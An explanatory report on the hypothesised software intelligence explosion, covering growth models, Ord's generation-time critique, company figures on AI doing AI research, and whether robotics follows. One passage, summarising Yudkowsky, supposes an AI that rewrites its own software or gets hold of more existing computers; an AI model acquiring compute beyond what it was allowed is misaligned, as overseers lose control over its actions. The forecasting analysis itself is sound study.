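# The software-driven singularity and the argument that robotics comes next

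## The software-driven singularity and the claim that robotics comes next

A software-driven singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over improving AI and make years of progress in months, without new computer hardware. Many forecasters who expect one also expect robotics to come next. They expect AI to master the work people do at a computer first, after which physical work will limit progress. They then expect robots to catch up soon, because much better AI will be designing or controlling them. *And then we get the robots*, a critical essay in Inference Magazine, attributes this expectation to most narrative accounts of the subject.

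The software-driven singularity is more precisely called a software intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the speed at years of advances in months or less. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. Some models of AI progress contain such a point, but Chan and colleagues treat it as the point where the models break down, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

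In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume fixed hardware to test whether software improvements alone would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. They expect the supply of chips to keep growing in reality, which would make an explosion more likely.

### AI research, compute and software

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* broadly divides the work of building a leading AI model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely, listing more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running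 training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. One task is to watch a training run, catch faults as they emerge and fix them. Nearly all of this work happens on a computer, which is why people think AI could do it without a body. The phases also depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a process in which a failure at any step can hold up the whole.

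The other ingredient is compute, the hardware available for training AI systems, running them and testing research ideas. Developers get more of it by spending more money or buying better chips. With the same algorithms and similar data, more compute tends to produce a more capable model. Forethought gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model that was essentially a larger GPT-2. GPT-3 could write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent.

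In this debate, software means nearly everything else: the structure of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, the fine-tuning after the main training run, and the "scaffolding", the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work through a task in steps. Some software advances let a new system match an old one using less compute. Forethought cites an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Other advances let a system do something no earlier system could. The two kinds overlap, because a developer who needs less compute to train a model can use what is left over to train a bigger one. Software efficiency is the general term for how much AI capability or AI labour a fixed amount of compute yields.

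AI has advanced through growth in both hardware and software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better training algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and improvements made after the main training run contributed perhaps another threefold, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. Together, these come to more than 30-fold a year. If hardware stopped growing, software alone would provide roughly ninefold, so AI would advance more slowly than before if software progress continued at its 2025 pace. A software intelligence explosion requires AI researchers to raise software progress far above that pace and keep accelerating it.

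### Three feedback loops

The mechanism is a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, and that research produces better AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three such loops by what the AI improves.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | What one turn of the loop waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Training a new model: about three months, and much less for changes made after training |
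| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which design chips, manufacture them and build the machines that print them | Fitting new technology into factories and printing a stock of new chips: many months |
| Chip production | All the labour of making chips, from mining the materials to building and running the factories | Building new chip factories: years |

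The software loop can run fastest because it has the shortest delays. An AI company that trains a better model can set it to work on the next one almost at once, on machines it already owns. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. Building new factories takes longer still. All of these delays might shrink as AI speeds up the technology behind them, so the estimates apply better to the start of an explosion than to its later course.

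AI companies are also likely to automate their own work first. They can generate the data they need, have direct access to their own workflows, and gain the most from a short feedback loop. Chip research is harder for outsiders to learn because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside a few firms, and because testing an idea requires making something physical. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

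Davidson and colleagues expect the earlier loops to keep running when later ones start, which makes three kinds of explosion possible. Software improvements alone might drive one. If they are too weak, software and chip technology together might drive what they call an AI-technology explosion, which still needs no robots. A full-stack explosion draws on all three loops and is the only one driven partly by the automation of physical work. A weak software loop therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion, but the explosion would be slower and would depend on factories.

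### From Good's machine to the Forethought reports

The idea predates the technology. In a lecture at IBM, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows (Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*).

Good (1965) gave the better-known version six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent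 machine within the twentieth century.

The argument does not distinguish a machine's software from its hardware or specify how much better each successor would be. If each generation improved less than the last, the process would gradually stop. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularized the term "singularity", emphasized the arrival of superhuman intellect itself.

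In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the missing step as a question about returns, asking how much more thinking an AI gets back when it invests its thinking in becoming a better thinker. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. Below one, the reaction dies away. Slightly above one it grows steadily, and well above one it explodes. In the explosive scenario, an AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of more existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

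Forethought's 2025 reports addressed both open points. Eth and Davidson held hardware fixed and used historical data to estimate the returns to software research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill added the slower feedback loops through chips and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse then placed the intelligence explosion at the start of a longer sequence, in which it leads to a burst of new technology and then to an industrial explosion. In that last stage, robots and automated factories can make more of themselves, so physical production grows at an accelerating rate.

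### Three meanings of "robotics is next"

People who say that robotics is next may mean any of three things, and they often slide between them.

People who say robotics comes next may mean that machines will take over physical labour next. Investors in robotics tend to talk this way. Fortune (2026) reported the case for Skild, which makes general-purpose software for robots. The argument is that OpenAI opened the market for digital knowledge work, and Skild hopes to do the same for physical labour.

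People who say robotics comes next may mean that physical work becomes the next bottleneck once thinking is abundant. A reader commenting on the Inference Magazine essay imagines that someone invents superintelligent AI, but the existing robots are too few and too crude to replace people, however well they are programmed. In this scenario, better robots require research and factories, and people still have to do the physical work for both. Progress speeds up gradually until the whole cycle can run without people.

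Or they may mean that robots are the next self-reinforcing loop, with robots building the factories that build more robots.

The order in which kinds of work are automated does not show what limits AI progress. If robots learn to fold sheets and clear tables a few years after AI has taken over office work, the limit during those years might be electricity or chips. Anthropic names chip fabrication, grid expansion and the bandwidth of the links between machines as possible limits, and a robot that clears tables would not ease any of them.

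Even if physical work is the bottleneck, AI could do much to relieve it without better robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a stage in which AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones and get advice in real time. It roughly estimates a tenfold rise in physical output: about a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling as former office workers move into manual jobs.

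A world could be full of useful robots and still have no loop in which robots build more robots. If people still mine the ore, cut the gears and build the factories, the number of robots grows only as fast as people can make them. The loop closes when machines can do all of those jobs. The factories and machines must be able to reproduce themselves as a group, though no single robot needs to copy itself.

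A full-stack explosion could happen without a software explosion before it. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, neither software nor chip technology is enough to make progress accelerate. A full-stack explosion begins anyway, at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024, and becomes extremely fast much later. In their usual ordering, they expect the loop after software to be chip technology, which consists of research and design, and robots to come third.

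### The argument in six premises

The full argument, from AI research to a takeoff in robotics, needs all six of the following premises. They are in some tension, because robotics has to be hard enough to lag behind software but easy enough to advance quickly once the software is superhuman.

1. AI can take over AI research. Forethought's threshold is a system that can stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. That includes the people who choose what to work on, as well as those who write the code.

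2. The returns to that research are high enough. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so a growing AI workforce has to outrun the growing difficulty of the problems. In the standard model it does so if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency, a condition written as r above 1.

3. Fixed compute and limited data do not stop it. Experiments use compute, new models take months to train, and the supply of human writing on the internet grows slowly. The AI researchers would have to learn more from small experiments, shorten the training or do without some of it, and find other sources of data.

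4. Machines take over physical work later than cognitive work. Forethought argues that the cognitive tasks that matter most, AI research above all, are less wide-ranging than physical ones, leave far more records to learn from, and avoid the friction of the real world.

5. Physical work then limits progress. Cheap thinking does not by itself run a laboratory or put up a power station. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

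6. Superhuman software makes robotics advance fast. AI might do this as a researcher, by inventing better training methods, simulated practice worlds, hands and motors. It might also do it as a pilot. Another reader of Inference Magazine pointed out that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, and argued that an AI worth calling superhuman should do at least as well with the same machine.

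## When AI that improves AI speeds up

Once AI does all of AI research, progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which all progress consists of writing papers. At the start, the hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double software efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two researchers.

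Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many more papers each doubling needs than the last. Suppose each needs three times as many. Two researchers then take 3 months to write the six papers for the second doubling, and four researchers take 4.5 months to write the eighteen for the third. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing even though the workforce never stops growing. Now suppose each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, so that the second takes three. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, at which point the toy model has infinitely many researchers. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is exactly twice as many papers for each doubling, which keeps efficiency doubling every two months.

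### The growth equation

The standard model puts the same contest into an equation. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how human researchers produce new technology, and people who study AI progress have borrowed it:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

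The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. People working at the same time repeat one another's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. With λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by about 68%.

The exponent β captures ideas getting harder to find, or the fishing-out effect. It is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate, the figure people usually quote as a percentage a year:

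(dA/dt) / A = δ · L^λ / A^β

The denominator rises with A. With β = 0.5, a fourfold improvement in software halves the percentage growth that a given team can achieve. A research force of fixed size therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. In Jones's account, technology grew exponentially because the number of researchers did.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) integrates the equation to show how A depends on cumulative research effort. A^β grows in line with that effort, net of duplication. If there is no duplication (λ = 1), doubling all the research ever done eventually doubles A^β, so A itself doubles 1/β times.

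With duplication, software efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and this ratio is the returns to research effort, r. If the number of researchers, L, grows exponentially, software efficiency, A, settles into steady exponential growth at the rate that keeps L^λ/A^β constant. A must then double λ/β times for every doubling of L. Cumulative effort doubles as often as L does, so A also doubles λ/β times for every doubling of cumulative effort.

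### After full automation

Up to this point L has come from outside the model, because companies hire researchers at whatever rate they choose. Full automation changes this. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how much compute there is to run it and how efficiently the software uses that compute:

L = C · A

Substituting this into the growth equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

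and the proportional growth rate becomes δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). With C fixed, only the last factor changes. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. The two cases correspond to r above 1 and r below 1.

The r in this result describes human research as well as AI research, so economists can try to estimate it from the record of human researchers before anyone has automated the work.

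The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. After each doubling of A, the growth rate is 2^(λ−β) times what it was, so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3, r is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last.

### A worked example

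If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, and software efficiency at the moment of full automation is growing at a rate that would double it every six months, the first doubling takes about 0.46 years. That is slightly less than six months because growth speeds up during the doubling. The second doubling takes 0.84 times as long, or about 0.39 years, and the third takes about 0.32. Each doubling time is the same fraction of the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time of 0.46 / (1 − 0.84), or about 2.9 years. At that date A is infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

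If λ is halved to 0.375 and nothing else changes, the first doubling takes 0.52 years and each later one takes 1.09 times as long as the one before. The workforce still grows, but too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of the problems. The table compares both cases with the borderline one, with A starting at 1.

| | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
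| First doubling | 0.46 years | 0.50 years | 0.52 years |
| Each later doubling, relative to the last | 0.84 | 1 | 1.09 |
| A after 1 year | 5.5 | 4 | 3.6 |
| A after 2 years | 113 | 16 | 11 |
| A after 2½ years | 3,100 | 32 | 18 |
| A becomes infinite | after 2.9 years | never | never |

The three paths are hard to tell apart in the first year. People inside a company, with noisy measurements of software efficiency, might not know which path the company was on until the second year.

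Software can also improve quickly in a fizzle, because the starting rate matters as much as r in the first few months. In an example from Forethought, software is already doubling once a month when full automation arrives, with r at only 0.7. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. With the same start and r at 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

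### One number for software

The step L = C · A simplifies by treating better software as if it always meant more researchers of the same quality. That fits improvements that let a model run on less compute, but others make it more capable with the same compute. Chan and colleagues show that the derivation also works for gains in capability if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

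Tadepalli objects to treating quality and quantity as interchangeable. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits A into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and efficiency (how much work a unit of compute yields on those tasks).

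Each part can hold the other back. If only efficiency improves, the AI workforce grows, but research waits for the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the fixed stock of compute has to spread over all of them. Tadepalli derives two conditions for a software intelligence explosion, and both must hold:

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

The exponent η measures how quickly efficiency rises with the general level of AI technology, and μ measures how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. Here it lies between 0 and 1, so more work on other tasks is a poor substitute for a missing one. If η equals 1, the first condition is the familiar r > 1. The second condition is new, and overall progress is limited by whichever is slower, efficiency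 gains or automation.

In this model, the share of tasks that only humans can do never reaches zero, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough. Full automation is therefore not strictly necessary. However, r above 1 is no longer sufficient for an explosion while people still do part of the work.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

Both models assume that progress depends on A raised to some power. Forethought gives theoretical and empirical reasons for this. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and each idea tends to improve software by some proportion, such as by halving cost. For decades, each doubling of the cumulative production of transistors and solar panels has cut their cost by a roughly steady percentage. But Forethought describes most of this evidence as speculative or indirect, and says the whole analysis could be overturned if the assumption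 is wrong.

The most thorough challenge to it is *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, August 2026), which examines what the model implies about singularities and how much of this depends on the choice of equation. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, writes r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. This report calls that exponent m, because it uses r for λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because they always cross 1 together, but their values can differ. In the worked example, m is 1.25 and r is 1.5.

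If dA/dt = k · A^m, growth is exponential when m is exactly 1 and ends in a singularity when m is any larger, even 1.001. The power law therefore cannot describe growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date.

Ord shows that this gap comes from the form of the equation. Let the speed of progress be any function of software efficiency, dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to climb a small step dA is dA / f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting value to infinity is the sum of all those steps:

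t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, A becomes infinite at time t*, which is the singularity. Otherwise, A stays finite at all times. Growth is faster than exponential if f(A) rises faster than A, but a singularity requires f(A) to rise fast enough to make the integral finite.

The function f(A) = A · log A meets the first requirement but not the second. Under dA/dt = A · log A, log A grows exponentially, so A is an exponential of an exponential. Each doubling is shorter than the last, as in the worked example. But the nth doubling takes time roughly proportional to 1/n, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. In the worked example, the times shrink by a constant ratio, so their sum is finite.

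Ord suggests that such an equation might arise if each of A AI researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers learn a little from one another. Their total contribution would then be proportional to A · log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for a similar reason, and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Ord admits that the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and a little extra duplication or difficulty would push growth out of it. If this were the whole critique, it would be a minor qualification to the standard model.

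### Generation time

The more serious objection is that the growth equation is continuous, so it assumes that every tiny improvement in software immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, an AI company has to find an improvement, build it into a system, train or modify that system, and deploy it. Ord calls the time needed to complete this loop once the "generation time", by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions.

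A microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker behaves the same way. Each time the sound goes around the loop, it comes back louder. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. These steps are so short that a continuous equation describes the squeal well enough, but such an equation may not work for steps of several months.

If every generation takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, however large the improvements are, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord takes the case where each generation adds A² to A. This rule produces a singularity when applied continuously, but when applied one generation at a time it produces doubly exponential growth, which is extremely fast yet finite at every date. A singularity is also impossible if generations get shorter but never fall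 below some minimum length.

A singularity therefore needs generations that shrink towards zero, and they have to shrink fast enough. Write Tₙ for the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ for the improvement it brings. Ord proves that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
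2. The sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite, so that the improvements do not peter out below some ceiling.

The second condition is easy to meet. It is enough for each generation to add the same amount, or even for the nth generation to add only 1/n. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends almost entirely on the first condition, which requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet it, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum and produce no singularity.

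The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of the first sort in 1985, when computers doubled in speed about every two years. If AI did the work of making them faster, each doubling would also double the speed of the AI researchers and halve the time to the next doubling. The first doubling would take two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the series would end after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speeds need not double each time. The series still ends in a finite time if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

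Ever shorter doubling times for A show that growth is faster than exponential, but it is a common mistake to conclude from them that a singularity is coming. The doubling time does not measure how long a generation takes. A loop that doubles A in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two. If each generation takes three months but multiplies A by more than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, likewise notes that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next.

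### How much the missing singularity matters

Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, yet there is no singularity. In the second, the nth generation takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and a singularity occurs even though each generation adds only 1/n to A.

The cases also show that knowing whether a process has a singularity can reveal little about its speed. If both processes start at A = 1 and time is measured in years, A reaches a value with more than 600 digits early in the third year of the first process. In the second, A has only roughly tripled by then, and the singularity is about a century from the start.

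A less extreme comparison uses the worked example's values, λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 and the same starting rate, but brings improved AI researchers into service only once every three months. In between, the existing workforce continues at its old strength. After three years, A is about 1,300, while the continuous model has already gone to infinity. The continuous model reached 1,300 after 2.4 years, about seven months earlier. After four years, A is about ten million. Three-month generations therefore prevent the singularity but still allow a very fast explosion, as long as each generation can improve on the last by a larger multiple each time.

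Ord's argument therefore does little to weaken the claims of people who use "singularity" loosely to mean a few years of very rapid change. They only need the equation to fit for a while, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. The argument is a stronger objection to forecasts that rely on the last stretch of the curve. In the continuous example, the first twenty doublings take about 2.8 years, and infinitely many more follow within 33 days. The twenty-first takes five days, and the forty-first takes less than four hours. If training a new model takes weeks, progress couldn't follow that part of the curve.

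### What sets a floor under generation time

The shortest possible generation depends on which part of the system is improving. Ord gives decades for a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's best chips, months for improving the main training run, and seconds for rewriting the scaffolding around a model.

The loops that last seconds change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A model that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffolding will probably find some improvements and then run out, because the model inside the scaffolding stays the same. Further progress requires the slower loops, so the slowest step that cannot be skipped limits how fast AI can keep improving.

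Today that step is usually training, which takes months. With hardware fixed, halving the length of a run also halves the computation, unless better software makes up the difference. In Forethought's example, a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient. The developer could then cut the run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Repeating this would shorten each run further, and Forethought argues that runs could in principle approach zero length. It adds that the present length is a compromise, and that a company whose model would be out of date within weeks would choose a shorter run.

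Ord agrees that generation times might fall by a large factor, but expects them to reach some minimum in each kind of loop. Training is also only part of a generation. Developers have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works, and check that the new system is better than the old one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* lists the rising cost of such checks as a possible limit on growth. Neither side has much evidence about how short a generation can get. No one has tried to make generations as short as possible at the expense of everything else in AI development.

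Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, uses a spreadsheet model to estimate how much retraining would delay a software intelligence explosion. If the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining. If the run lasts 30 days, it takes about twice as long. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion lasts more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second. On these figures, retraining extends an explosion from a few months to about a year. That is a long delay for anyone planning a response, but still a short time by the standards of most technologies.

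### What remains of the fast scenarios

Once generation time has reached its floor, the shape of growth depends on what each generation adds. If it adds a fixed amount, A rises in a straight line. If it multiplies A by a fixed factor, growth is exponential. If the factor itself keeps rising, growth stays faster than exponential, as in the three-month example. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers the fixed factor quite plausible and sketches an explosion in four phases:

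1. Human researchers drive exponential progress at something like the familiar rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its floor. Progress is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Software approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Only the second phase resembles the standard model with r above 1. The resemblance weakens as generation time approaches its minimum, because the growth rate rises more and more slowly.

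How fast software improves in the third phase depends on the floor, which is the minimum time a generation takes, and on the gain per generation. The standard model includes neither. If each generation doubles software efficiency and takes three months, efficiency rises 16-fold a year, compared with fourfold at the starting rate in the worked example. If each takes a week, 52 doublings would raise efficiency more than a quadrillionfold in a year, though software would almost certainly hit a ceiling before then.

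Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other kind of program could do with the same chips. The training data may lack information that people rarely put into words, or the first AI to improve itself may have weaknesses that stop its improvement early. The standard equation cannot represent any of these ceilings because it makes diminishing returns equally steep at every level of A. Ord points out that such a curve never levels off by itself, so a modeller has to add the ceiling separately.

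In the derivation, A measures how efficiently AI labour runs, so Ord describes the result as a labour explosion. This may be a lower bound on what would happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful. But abundant labour does not guarantee ability in every field. Recent AI progress has relied heavily on training with tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and Ord notes that an AI with unlimited compute might still stall where no such marking exists. Chan and colleagues write that an otherwise superhuman AI might not be superhuman at some tasks, such as handling physical objects.

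Some measures could even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system becomes perfectly reliable on a set of tasks, the average time it works before making a mistake becomes infinite, though its share of correct answers has only risen to 100%. Ord makes a similar point about the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete. An AI with an infinite horizon would be completely reliable on the kinds of computer task in the test, but it could still learn more slowly than a person.

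A software intelligence explosion could still be fast and dangerous. Ord stresses that AI could make progress dangerously fast without changing the shape of the curve. If it merely made everything happen ten times as fast, a decade of ordinary progress would take a year.

The critique does change what measurements can establish. In the standard model, if r is above 1 at full automation and stays there, a singularity follows. In Ord's more general setting, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out a singularity, because slow growth in one stretch can give way to faster growth in another. For example, if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would remain finite for ever, even though the early figures look like the start of a singularity. Ord still counts a high measured return as evidence for an explosion and a low one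 as evidence against, but thinks forecasters should also track how quickly generation times are falling and how far they can fall. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report generation times, particularly for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it, in which a model learns from automatically marked attempts.

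## How much of AI research AI does, and what research effort buys

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI does. The figures rose quickly, but the two companies count different things, and neither set directly measures how much faster AI is improving as a result.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's simplest measure is the share of the code it approves that AI systems wrote. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026.

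A newer measure is meant to cover research and development as a whole. It appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents (AI systems that use tools to work through tasks with many steps) and how the company divides up its compute. The research and development measure grades work on Epoch AI's automation scale. At the "AI leads" level, AI does most of the work while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises. Less than 1% of the work was at that level in February 2026, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Chan and colleagues give 1% for March and 26% for August.

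People are still involved in the 26%. 杨 adds that by August more than 90% of the work had reached at least "AI collaborates", a lower level, but none had reached full autonomy.

For each task, OpenAI estimates how long it would take a person and whether the agent completed it. OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46% in October. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, the software that runs finished models.

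These percentages describe the tasks that researchers choose to give agents, and the mix of tasks changes over time. Researchers give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which lowers the success rate, but they also hold back work they expect an agent to botch, which raises it. In September, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, though high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. Long tasks also needed more help. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged these outcomes, and OpenAI excluded uncertain ones.

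The companies also report how much agent labour they use. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the figure was $2,400 in the November report. But these figures measure only inputs, since an agent may spend a day on something a researcher would have done in an hour or would not have bothered to do.

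Two results suggest that the agents cannot yet replace the staff. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Epoch gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

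### Why the share of code is not the share of research

Anthropic counts writing code as engineering rather than research. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI then writes all of that code instantly. The other 60% of the work still takes as long as before, so the researcher can do at most 1.7 times as much.

AI also changes what code gets written. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. People would never have written much of it by hand. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret Anthropic's finding that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

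People give smaller numbers when asked directly about their productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these estimates. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic staff put theirs at about four times with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. An earlier METR trial had found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

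An accurate figure for staff productivity still wouldn't show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only once AI helped its staff roughly ten times as much as it did at the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double once staff worked about five times as fast. If the fourfold figure is right, Anthropic's estimate puts the doubling point at a 40-fold productivity gain, which is far off, while Redwood's puts it at fivefold, which Anthropic has nearly reached.

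Anthropic has some evidence about the research half of the work too. It compared its researchers' choices about what to do next in a project with its models' choices. Claude models from 2025 made better choices than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This comparison is more relevant to a software intelligence explosion than any count of code, though choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project.

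### Estimating r from past research

The company figures are about how much of the labour AI supplies. Whether that labour would set off an explosion after full automation depends on r, the returns to research effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by Epoch AI.

They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language, using a database of academic publications. Counting papers rather than researchers has the advantage of giving more weight to productive researchers, who publish more. To measure output, they used existing estimates of how quickly each field had cut the compute needed for a given performance. They then fitted the standard growth equation to both series. The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with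 language models at the top, but the ranges were wide and included values below 1.

Taken literally, these values of r imply a very fast explosion. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at this level and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would reach ten times its 2026 pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

Ho and Whitfill trust their own numbers much less than that. A measure of effort based on papers about language misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, relies on "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision. So they tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute after late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. With compute weighted at two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software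 efficiency grew about threefold a year. That puts r just below the threshold of 1, while all three estimates based on papers were above it.

The second measure has the opposite gap because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. Output is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant, although models trained to reason at length may have sped up progress.

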